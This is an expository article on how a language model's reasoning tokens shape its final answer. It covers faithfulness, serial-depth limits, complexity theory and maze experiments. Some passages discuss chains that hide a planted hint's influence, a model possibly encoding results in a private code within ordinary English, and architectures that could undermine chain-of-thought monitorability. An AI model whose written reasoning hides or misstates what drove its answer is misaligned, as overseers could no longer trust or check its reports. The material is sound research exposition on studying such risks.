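# How reasoning tokens shape a language model's final answer, and how far they explain it

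## How a reasoning model answers from tokens it has written

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it gives an answer. Asked how many six-inch pieces a four-foot wire yields, the model may first write that four feet make 48 inches and that 48 divided by 6 is 8, and then reply "8". Researchers usually call the intermediate text a chain of thought (CoT). On hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, the extra text raises accuracy considerably. Because most of it is readable English, people also take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. To distinguish these two uses, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, call the symbols the model generates before its final answer *reasoning tokens*, and call the same symbols *reasoning text* when a person reads them for their English meaning. Researchers disagree about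 how well the text explains the answer, and the disagreement depends on how the model produces the tokens and how they affect what it generates next.

### Tokens, context and the generation loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model handles each token as a number from a fixed vocabulary. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with freely downloadable weights, are convenient examples because their format is public. Their vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The context is all the text the model can use to produce the next token, including the instructions, the question and what it has written so far. For gpt-oss, the context can be up to 131,072 tokens long.

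A forward pass is one run of the network's layers over the context, and it ends by giving every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers and the smaller one has 24. Within a layer, attention lets the computation at one position draw on earlier positions, giving some of them much weight and others almost none. In half of the gpt-oss layers, attention covers only 128 tokens, while in the other half it covers the whole context. The original question therefore remains directly available to the passes that produce the answer, even after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

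The software running the model then picks one token. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable one. More often it samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can lead to different reasoning on different runs.

The software appends the chosen token to the context, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. Levy and colleagues write the loop as

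$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model together with the sampling step, and $\oplus$ means "append". It repeats until the model produces a token that signals the end. Nothing but the sequence carries over from one pass to the next. In practice the software does keep a store of internal values for earlier tokens, the key-value cache, and later passes read from it through attention. But Levy and colleagues point out that this cache holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens themselves, so it saves time without adding information. (What a single pass can compute has limits, which is where the view of reasoning tokens as stored intermediate results begins.)

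Some experimental systems feed the network's internal vectors back in place of sampled tokens. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines two of them, COCONUT and CODI. Those steps leave no text to read, so the question of whether the text explains the answer does not apply to them in the same way.

### Where the reasoning stops and the answer starts

The model writes its answer with the same loop it used for its reasoning. In gpt-oss, marker tokens separate the two. OpenAI (2025), in its guide to the models' Harmony response format, describes an "analysis" channel for the chain of thought and a "final" channel for the reply, and lists the 36 token numbers the model outputs for the question "What is 2 + 2?" Three tokens open the analysis message, and 18 spell out the reasoning, in which the model notes the question, remarks that it is simple arithmetic and reminds itself to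 provide the answer. Six more close that message and open the final one, eight make up "2 + 2 = 4." and the last one stops the loop. The digit 2 has the same token number, 17, in both the reasoning and the answer. As Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning*, a parser outside the model reads the markers and routes the text into separate streams; the model learned in training to keep the scratch work out of the final channel.

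Tokens mark the border between reasoning and answer, so whoever runs the model can move it. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes a fine-tuning set-up in which the researchers wrote the header of the final channel into the context, so that gpt-oss went straight to the answer. Ronacher describes software for DeepSeek's models that switches reasoning on by inserting the opening marker and off by inserting the closing one. Ordinary text can also change the amount of reasoning. For example, the line "Reasoning: high" in the system message, the instructions before the conversation, makes gpt-oss write longer chains. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, the larger gpt-oss model scored 50.4% at the low setting, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, without tools.

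Users often don't see the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises developers to show a summary instead, written and filtered by another model. The summary can omit things that the reasoning tokens contained, and it had no part in producing the answer. Once gpt-oss has given a final answer, the software should drop the reasoning before the next turn, unless the model is still in the middle of using a tool. If a user then asks how the model arrived at its answer, the model's context contains the answer but not the reasoning.

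### From step-by-step prompts to trained reasoning

The practice began with prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the method its present name, though a survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), names the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues as a forerunner. Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples, with the steps written out, before each question. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model then solved 56.9% of the GSM8K school word problems, up from 17.9%, while models well below 100 billion parameters gained little or nothing. In a control experiment, the examples gave the steps after the answer. Another Google model, LaMDA, solved 6.1% of the problems this way, compared with 6.5% with no steps and 14.3% with the steps first. A token can depend only on what precedes it, so steps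 that follow the answer cannot help to produce it. The control also counts against the idea that the worked examples helped merely by getting the model to draw on relevant knowledge.

Developers then moved from prompting for such text to training models to produce it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement, reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, but does not explain how the reward worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the version called R1-Zero, a rule-based checker rewarded only a correct final answer and the proper use of the markers. During training, the score on the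 same contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer. This is outcome-based reinforcement learning, since the reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was true, relevant or complete. DeepSeek departed from this somewhat for the finished R1, adding a reward for keeping the chain in one language and, for harmlessness, scoring the reasoning along with the reply. With gpt-oss, OpenAI put no direct optimization pressure on the chain.

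### Two routes from question to answer

The loop gives a simple account of what reasoning tokens do for the answer: they are extra context. Write $q$ for the question, $c$ for a chain and $a$ for an answer. Then

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, c)$$

The first factor, $p(c \mid q)$, is the probability that the model writes this chain given the question. The second, $p(a \mid q, c)$, is the probability of the answer given both the question and the chain. Multiplying the two and summing over all possible chains gives the overall probability of the answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this decomposition in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, and *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) had already treated the chain as a hidden variable to sum over. Researchers estimate the sum from samples because it has too many terms to compute in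 full. The gpt-oss vocabulary allows about $10^{53}$ sequences of just ten tokens. Zhou and colleagues also stress that this overall probability differs from the probability of the same answer when the model has to reply without a chain.

In a single run, the model samples one reasoning chain and then an answer given that chain, without averaging over the other chains it might have written.

The question appears in both factors, so it can influence the answer in two ways. It can affect which chain the model writes, and the chain then affects the answer. It can also affect the answer while the chain stays the same, because the model can still attend to the question when it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls the first the mediated path and the second a direct shortcut. "Shortcut" is perhaps too harsh as a general term, because the direct path also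 has unobjectionable uses, such as attending to a multiple-choice question again to match a result to the letter C.

An example with invented probabilities shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a model can write only two chains for the wire question from Wei and colleagues. One converts feet to inches and arrives at 8. The other multiplies 4 by 6 and arrives at 24, a mistake that a smaller PaLM model actually made. Suppose also that the model writes the first chain with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, and that it answers correctly with probability 0.95 after the first and 0.10 after the second. The overall probability of a correct answer is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695.

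Adding a misleading cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 24, might make the model more likely to write the faulty chain and change nothing else. Or it might leave the probability of each chain unchanged but make a right answer less likely after either one.

| | Sound chain | Faulty chain | Right after sound chain | Right after faulty chain | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
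| No cue | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.695 |
| Cue acts through the chain | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Cue acts directly | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.435 |

Accuracy drops by nearly the same amount in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two routes. To separate them, an experimenter can leave the cue in the prompt but paste in chains that the model wrote without it. Accuracy should return to 0.695 if the cue acts through the chain and stay at 0.435 if it acts directly. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this logic, known as causal mediation analysis, to language models. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the question changes but the reasoning stays fixed, and the indirect effect is the change that passes through the reasoning.

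In real cases, a cue will often have both effects, and the combined loss need not equal the sum of the separate losses. If the cue did both here, accuracy would fall to 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27, a loss of 0.425. The separate losses, 0.255 and 0.26, sum to 0.515. The share of a cue's effect attributed to the chain therefore depends on how the experimenter divides the overlap.

The transcripts would also look different. When the cue acts directly, two in five of the runs with a sound chain reach 8 in the text but answer 24, so a reader can notice that something is wrong. When the cue acts through the chain, the faulty multiplication leads to 24, and the text may never mention the professor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports this pattern in experiments with planted hints, where chains that never mentioned the hint could still carry part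 of its influence on the answer.

### What it would take for the text to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer, and merely plausible if all it does is convince a reader. A chain of thought can validly derive the right result and still fail to describe the computation that produced it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that sampling a chain first and then an answer given that chain does not guarantee faithfulness.

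Jia and colleagues break the idea down into three properties of the chain $C$ in relation to the prompt $P$ and the answer $A$.

*Sufficiency* means that the chain determines the answer. Formally, the entropy $H(A \mid C)$, which measures how uncertain the answer remains once the chain is known, is low. If we score the answer to the wire question only as right or wrong, the uncertainty without the cue is 0.89 bits before seeing the chain (a fair coin has one bit) and 0.34 bits on average afterwards. When the cue acts directly, 0.77 bits remain after seeing the chain, so the chain predicts the answer much less well.

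*Completeness*, as Jia and colleagues use the term, means that the chain carries everything in the question that bears on the answer. Formally, $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, which means that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer for someone who already knows the chain. A cue violates completeness if it affects the answer without going through the chain. If it acts only through the chain, completeness holds, because given the same chain, the chance of a right answer is the same with or without the cue. So a chain can be complete in this sense and never name the cue. Zaman and Srivastava would call such a chain incomplete, because they use the word for a chain whose text leaves out an influence on the answer.

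*Necessity* means that changing the chain changes the answer. The chain in the example is necessary because replacing the sound chain with the faulty one lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.95 to 0.10. Establishing this requires intervening on the chain, since transcripts alone can't show it. A model may be able to solve a problem with no reasoning tokens and still give a different answer when someone puts a faulty chain in its context, so a chain can be necessary in this sense even if the model could have solved the problem without it.

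None of the three properties guarantees the others. A model might get its answer from the question alone and also write a chain that ends in the same number, in which case the chain is sufficient but not necessary. In the direct-cue case, the chain is necessary, since swapping it lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.60 to 0.05, but it is not complete. A model that answered "8" to every question would trivially pass the completeness test. Jia and colleagues therefore require all three properties for a faithful chain, and they propose training methods that strengthen the mediated route.

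Together, these properties describe how information flows through the reasoning tokens, but a person reading the chain wants to know more than that. Three claims about the chain should be kept separate. The first is that the tokens causally affect the answer, which swapping chains can show. The second is that they do so through their ordinary meaning, so that "48 inches" contributes to the answer as a statement about length and not as a pattern with some other function inside the model. Testing this requires finer changes, such as a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but alters the tokens, or a small edit that reverses the meaning but leaves nearly everything else in place. The third is that a reader can learn the real basis of the answer from the text.

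Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. When the professor's remark makes the model more likely to write the faulty chain, the multiplication of 4 by 6 does affect the answer, and may well do so through its ordinary arithmetical meaning, but the text does not show why the model multiplied. In principle, the reverse can also happen. A chain could correctly explain why the model answered 24 even though the model would have given that answer whatever the chain said.

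## The view that reasoning tokens store intermediate results

On one view, reasoning tokens store intermediate results, so each pass of a language model leaves behind something that later passes can build on. Someone who multiplies 347 by 26 on paper does the same when they write down 2,082 and 6,940 before adding them, because it is hard to keep the first product in mind while working out the second. Levy and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view, which they call State over Tokens. In computing, the state of a process is whatever it needs to continue. The marks on a half-finished tic-tac-toe grid, for example, determine which moves remain, but they don't show the order in which the earlier moves were played.

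### The whiteboard and the Catalan numbers

Levy and colleagues explain the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but every ten seconds their memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, they have time to read the board, think a little and add one word. The words represent the reasoning tokens, and the ten seconds represent the limited computation of one forward pass. The update rule of the generation loop, $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, expresses the same constraint, since the model $M$ receives only the sequence $S_k$.

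A sensible person in that room would write down partial results. They might do several calculations in their head and write only the last, or use a private shorthand. An onlooker who read the board as an account of the person's thinking could then go wrong in two ways, and Levy and colleagues illustrate both with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

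A procedure that reads the list so far and appends the next number produces the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It computes the last one as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. The procedure needs the earlier numbers, but the list doesn't show the five products or that the procedure added them. A different procedure could have produced the same list by multiplying 14 by 3, using a known formula for the ratio of neighbouring Catalan numbers. A third might compute two numbers per cycle and write only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. Levy and colleagues use the term "misconception of completeness" for the assumption that the written text shows all the work.

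The second mistake, the misconception of shared meaning, is to assume that the procedure uses the symbols with the meaning a reader would give them. Suppose the procedure adds ten to every number before writing it and subtracts ten after reading it. The board then shows 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At the end, the procedure subtracts ten from 52 and reports 42, the sixth Catalan number. It works as well as the original, although the numbers on the board are not Catalan numbers.

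The examples show that tokens can carry a computation forward without describing it, so a chain can improve the answer and still mislead the reader. The procedure and its code are made up, so the examples show only that this is possible, not that real chains do it.

### How much one pass can do

The analogy depends on the ten-second limit, because with unlimited time the person could solve the whole problem in one interval and wouldn't need the board. For a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, the limit comes from the number of layers. A pass can do an enormous number of operations in parallel, but an operation that uses the result of another has to come later in the stack of layers.

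Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this for Google's Gemma 3 models. They break a pass into elementary operations on at most two numbers at a time and look for the longest sequence in which each operation depends on the one before. At full context length, the longest such sequence has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest model they examine and 11,662 in the largest. The length of the prompt hardly matters. For the largest model the bound is

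$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context, so doubling the context adds only 20 operations. (A sum over many positions is shallow because the network can add the numbers in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on.) Writing tokens is different. With 1,000 reasoning tokens, a chain of dependent operations can be up to about 1,000 times as long as in a single pass.

Developers have relied on this. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count operations slightly differently and put the serial depth of every open-weight reasoning model at 17,000 or below. That depth has grown slowly over the years, while models have come to write far more tokens. Less is public about closed models, but Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including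 GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Tracking five objects through a series of swaps

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and a question asks which object ends up in position 2 after five swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 4, then 2 and 3. A model that writes the arrangement after each swap produces the right-hand column of this table.

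| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| 3 and 5 | B D E A C |
| 1 and 4 | A D E B C |
| 2 and 3 | A E D B C |

The answer is E. The model gets each line by applying one swap to the line above, which is a small calculation. With 500 swaps instead of five, it would write 100 times as many lines, but no line would be harder to work out.

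Without the written lines, the model has to process all the swaps in one pass. It can't just count how often each swap occurs, because the order matters. Reversing the first two swaps, for example, gives D A C B E instead of B D C A E. The model can instead combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. The depth required therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps, but a given model has a fixed number of layers.

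### What extra steps add in theory

Complexity theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a transformer that answers immediately fits into this class because it has a fixed number of layers and a few layers of gates can imitate each of them. The MAJORITY gates reproduce the averaging in attention. The result assumes that the network's internal numbers have about $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of length $n$, which is enough to tell the positions apart.

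Finding the final order of five objects after a sequence of rearrangements is a standard example of a problem that appears to lie outside TC⁰. Barrington showed in 1986 that it is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class for circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with $\log n$. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most theorists believe, no transformer that answers at once can solve the problem for sequences of every length. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller, and according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it isn't even known whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

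Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the picture changes when the transformer may write tokens first. They write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens, and place this class between two familiar ones:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

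The left side means that whatever a Turing machine (the standard abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape) can do in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can do with about $t(n)$ tokens. The right side means that the transformer can't do anything that needs much more memory than its written tokens take up. The proof of the right side closely resembles the whiteboard comparison. A simulator computes one pass in a small workspace, writes down the resulting token, erases the workspace and starts the next pass from the tokens alone.

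The consequences depend on how many tokens the model may write.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading of the input, including the five-object problem |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

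For the second row, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer writing a logarithmic number of tokens can solve only problems in L, those solvable with logarithmic working memory. They could not find a concrete problem where so few tokens would help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, then lowered the upper bound to TC⁰ for transformers that use numbers without an exponent. If each token is one of two symbols and the model writes $\log_2 n$ of them, only $n$ different chains are possible. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one whose tokens are consistent with each other, so writing the tokens one after another doesn't let the model solve any problems outside TC⁰.

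The positive results in the last two rows rely on assumptions that the upper limits do not need. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealized attention that splits its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, whereas real models use softmax, a smoother weighting. They also let each layer normalize a chosen part of its input instead of all of it. In the Turing machine construction, a position may attend only to earlier positions and not to itself. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a newer result that transformers with softmax attention, precision of order $\log n$ and no cap on the number of tokens can simulate any Turing machine.

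Li and colleagues assume fixed-precision numbers, which are closer to the 16- or 32-bit arithmetic of real systems. Under that assumption, a transformer that answers without writing intermediate tokens is weaker still. It stays within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gates, so for long inputs it cannot tell whether a string contains an even number of ones. With $T$ tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can, including the even-or-odd problem once $T$ is proportional to the input length. This gain from writing tokens doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. They attribute it to feeding each token back as input, which resets the depth of that result to zero and lets the next pass use all its layers for the steps that follow. However, their theorem makes the generous assumption that a different network can be used for every input length.

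### What the chains in the proofs look like

Both proofs construct a transformer and the chain it writes, but the two chains are very different. In the construction of Li and colleagues, each token is the output of one gate in a circuit. The chain stores every intermediate result the transformer needs, but it is almost useless as an explanation because a reader would see only a long string of zeros and ones. The plan of the circuit, which specifies what each digit is for, is in the vectors that encode the positions.

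Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine produces a much more readable chain. Each token records the internal state the machine has just entered, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved along each tape. No token contains the whole tape, so to find out what is on the current square, a later pass adds up the recorded moves, finds the last step at which the machine was on that square, and retrieves what it wrote there. Anyone who knew how the tokens encode these records could replay the entire computation. This chain is a log that also serves as the state, although Levy and colleagues contrast state with a log of past cycles. A chain that serves as state can therefore still be readable.

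### Trained models on the five-object problem

Li and colleagues also trained three groups of small transformers from scratch on rearrangements of five objects. The first group learned to give only the final answer. The second learned to write out the arrangement after every step and took those arrangements back in as input. The third was trained to predict the same intermediate arrangements, one at each position of the question, but never received them as input. Only the second group solved the problem well. Without the written chain, accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions.

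Models in the third condition received the extra training signal that chains provide and still failed, so that signal alone can't explain why chains helped. In this experiment, the intermediate results had to return as input to be useful. On addition modulo 7, which lies within TC⁰, even shallow models in the third condition did well at moderate lengths, as expected from the theory.

The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so the TC⁰ limit probably doesn't explain why a large model fails on a list of 30 swaps. If one round of pairing took two layers, a 36-layer model could combine $2^{18}$ = 262,144 swaps in a single pass. More likely, training did not lead the model to this shortcut, whereas the step-by-step method is simple and the model can manage it once it can write down its steps. The researchers also designed the chains in these experiments, and a model that developed its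 own chain under outcome-based reinforcement learning might store something else.

### Are the tokens the only carrier?

Levy and colleagues describe the token sequence as the only thing that carries state between cycles. One objection is that the key-value cache also carries state, since it stores internal values. They reply that the model could recompute all of these values from the tokens, which is correct as a claim about information.

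But information in this sense is a poor measure of what helps a model answer. Under greedy decoding, the question and the weights determine every reasoning token, so the chain adds no information to the question either. The chain adds the results of computation the model has already done, and the cache also holds such results.

In the question about cutting a four-foot wire into six-inch pieces, some middle layer may already hold the length in inches by the end of the question. Later positions can use that value through attention, even if "48" never appears in the text. Discarding the cache would not change this, because the next pass over the same tokens would compute the value again at the same position. In a shorter web version of their paper, Levy and colleagues adjust the whiteboard story accordingly. Before each interval, the person re-reads the board from the beginning and tries to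 predict every word. This reconstructs the thinking behind the text before the person adds the next word, so the memory wipe is much less drastic than it first sounds.

There is a restriction on how later positions can use this work. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call it "depth-frozen". At position $t$, layer $\ell$ can read the states

$$\{(t', \ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

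that is, states from earlier positions and lower layers only. A result that first appears in layer 20 is available to layer 21 and above at every later position, but never to layer 1, and the cache doesn't keep the output of the top layer at all. In an ordinary transformer, then, unwritten results travel forwards and upwards, and a result can return to the bottom of the stack only as a sampled token. "Sole carrier" is too strong for what the model remembers from one token to the next, but it does describe the way back to the first layer. The argument about serial depth needs only that.

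Each token passes only a little information back to the model. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. The vector from which the model samples it might consist of 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits, though probably not all of them are useful. In the swapping problem, eight objects have 40,320 possible arrangements, or 15.3 bits, so a single token could record the arrangement if the vocabulary had a symbol for each one. Nine objects have 362,880 arrangements, or 18.5 bits, which is more than one token can carry. Most tokens carry far less than the maximum because they are easy to predict. For example, a word to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 carries about 0.15 bits. The model therefore has to spread its results over many tokens or work some of them out again.

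Several groups have tried widening this channel, and their results suggest that the bottleneck limits performance. Wang and colleagues feed the previous top-layer vector back into the first layer together with the sampled token. Their billion-parameter models match or approach ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They also often write shorter reasoning, as the state view would predict for a model that can store results elsewhere, though Wang and colleagues regard this evidence as preliminary. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, let every layer read the deeper layers of the previous position, which raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score on 17 benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%. When they fed back just one layer, a deep intermediate layer worked better than the last. Ordinary transformers seem to compute useful intermediate results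 that the shallow layers at the next position can't access.

In these new designs, information can also return to the first layer without passing through the tokens. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a chain of computation could then run through the whole context without being written down. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (Baert, 2026) describes how the same could happen in some looped networks, which run the same layers several times per token. The argument that tokens carry the model's state therefore depends on the architecture and needs checking again whenever the architecture changes.

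### Errors, training and the code

The state view explains the results of two of the control experiments by Wei and colleagues well. In one, the model wrote its steps after the answer, and they did not help. In the other, it wrote only a row of dots before answering and did no better than without them, which makes sense if dots store nothing.

This view also explains how a written mistake can spread. Suppose that after the third swap the model writes B D E C A instead of B D E A C. If it carries out the remaining two swaps correctly, it gets C D E B A and then C E D B A, which has the wrong object in first place. If the question asks only about position 2, the answer is still E, so the error would not show in the answer. The error might not spread, because the question is still in the context and a later pass could start again from the list of swaps. Cached work from before the slip might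 also help the model reach the right answer. Only experiments can establish how often models follow a written error and how often they recover.

The theorems have limited use for understanding trained models. An upper bound such as TC⁰ applies to any weights that meet its assumptions, including those that training produces, but the positive results prove only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their constructions do not show that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. The constructions also do not show that a model that writes steps relies on them.

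In theory, a trained model could write English sentences that encode something other than their ordinary meaning, much as a person could add ten to every number they write down. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on huge amounts of human text may incline a model to use words in line with their ordinary meaning, while a private code would go against those patterns and require extra computation to encode and decode. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that a token is only a snapshot of part of the computation, but they argue that models imitate written human reasoning and improve on it, so the chain often does set out the reasoning and can serve as an explanation. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern what training tends to produce, whereas the theory concerns what transformers can compute.

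Even when the model encodes its results in ordinary English, storing them and explaining them can require different text. To get from 14 to 42, the next pass needs the five numbers on the board. A reader who wants to know where 42 came from needs to see the five products and know that the procedure added them. Levy and colleagues doubt that one sequence of tokens can always serve both purposes well, because the model would have to describe its computation in the same tokens it uses to carry it out.

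## The view that reasoning tokens work as a learned prompt, whatever they say

If a chain of reasoning only has to help the model produce its next tokens, it doesn't have to make sense to a person. On this basis, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* that training teaches a model to insert tokens that make a correct answer more likely, and that any readable meaning in those tokens may be a by-product of the human text the model learned from. Adding a phrase or example to a prompt can improve the reply, and on this view, a reasoning model writes such an addition for itself each time.

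The claim is narrower than the title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages of a chain may be interpretable, but they say users can't rely on this when deciding whether to trust an answer. They also exempt tool calls, the commands a model sends to a search engine or another program, because outside software has to be able to process them.

### Adding text that raises the chance of a correct answer

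Kambhampati and colleagues express the idea as an inequality. For a task prompt $T$, there may be some additional text $PA$, a "prompt augmentation", such that

$$P(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T + PA), T)) > P(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T), T))$$

Here $\mathrm{LLM}(x)$ is what the model writes after the input $x$, and $\mathrm{Sol}(y, T)$ means that $y$ solves the task. The inequality therefore states that the model is more likely to solve the task with the extra text than without it. The model then has to learn a function that finds suitable text for each task:

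$$PA = f_\theta(T, \mathrm{LLM})$$

Logicians call this a Skolem function. Given that every task has some helpful addition, the function picks one for each task. Its inputs include the model's learned weights, $\theta$, so an addition that helps one model may do nothing for another.

For the wire question, a helpful addition might be "four feet is 48 inches" or a string that nobody can read. Kambhampati and colleagues point to research on jailbreaks, in which apparently random characters get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Those strings show that unreadable text can steer a model strongly. But a jailbreak pushes the model towards compliance whatever the request, whereas a reasoning chain has to lead to a different answer for each question.

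The inequality holds on any account in which reasoning helps, so it doesn't by itself favour the prompt view over the view that tokens store results. For example, a model that writes down the arrangement of five objects after every swap is also augmenting its prompt. The prompt view differs in its further claim that the helpful text needn't mean anything to a person.

This view also leaves open how the model finds helpful text. Adding "The answer is 8" to the wire question would help a great deal, but a model that can write it has already solved the problem. Computing $f_\theta$ can therefore be as hard as the task itself, and the inequality doesn't explain how a network computes it. Kambhampati and colleagues call prompt augmentation a "speculative" direction for research and suggest that the tokens may bring a problem closer to the examples the model saw in training. Most of their evidence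 supports the more modest claim that a chain can help without being a valid derivation.

### Mazes with the wrong search attached

The main experiment is in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same research group. It uses a planning task in which a program can check every intermediate step. The model receives a 30-by-30 grid with walls, a start and a goal, and has to give a sequence of moves from the start to the goal. Any legal route counts as correct, even if it isn't the shortest.

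The intermediate tokens record the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest sum of steps taken from the start and estimated steps remaining. Here the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the start has 0 steps taken and an estimated 3 remaining. The neighbouring cell (1, 4), if it isn't a wall, has 1 step taken and an estimated 2 remaining. The trace contains a "create" line for each cell that A* adds to the list and a "close" line for each cell it explores. A checking program can replay these lines and find the first illegal step, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that was never on the list.

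Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters, with a vocabulary of 944 tokens, on 500,000 problems each. The models started from random weights, so they knew nothing about language or mazes. Some learned to give only the solution, while others learned to write the correct A* trace first. A third group learned from swapped traces, in which each maze came with its own correct solution but the search trace of an unrelated maze.

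One set of training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and another from placing walls at random. The tests used 1,000 mazes of each of five types. Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have no loops, and "drunkard's walk" mazes are caves with open chambers. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved.

| Training mazes | Trace in training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
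|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The swapped traces worked about as well as the correct ones on Wilson mazes, and far better than no trace. For the models trained on mazes with random walls, the swapped traces worked better than the correct ones on every type of maze, including the unfamiliar ones. A second run from different starting weights gave the same ordering. Yet none of the traces these models wrote was a valid search of the maze they were solving.

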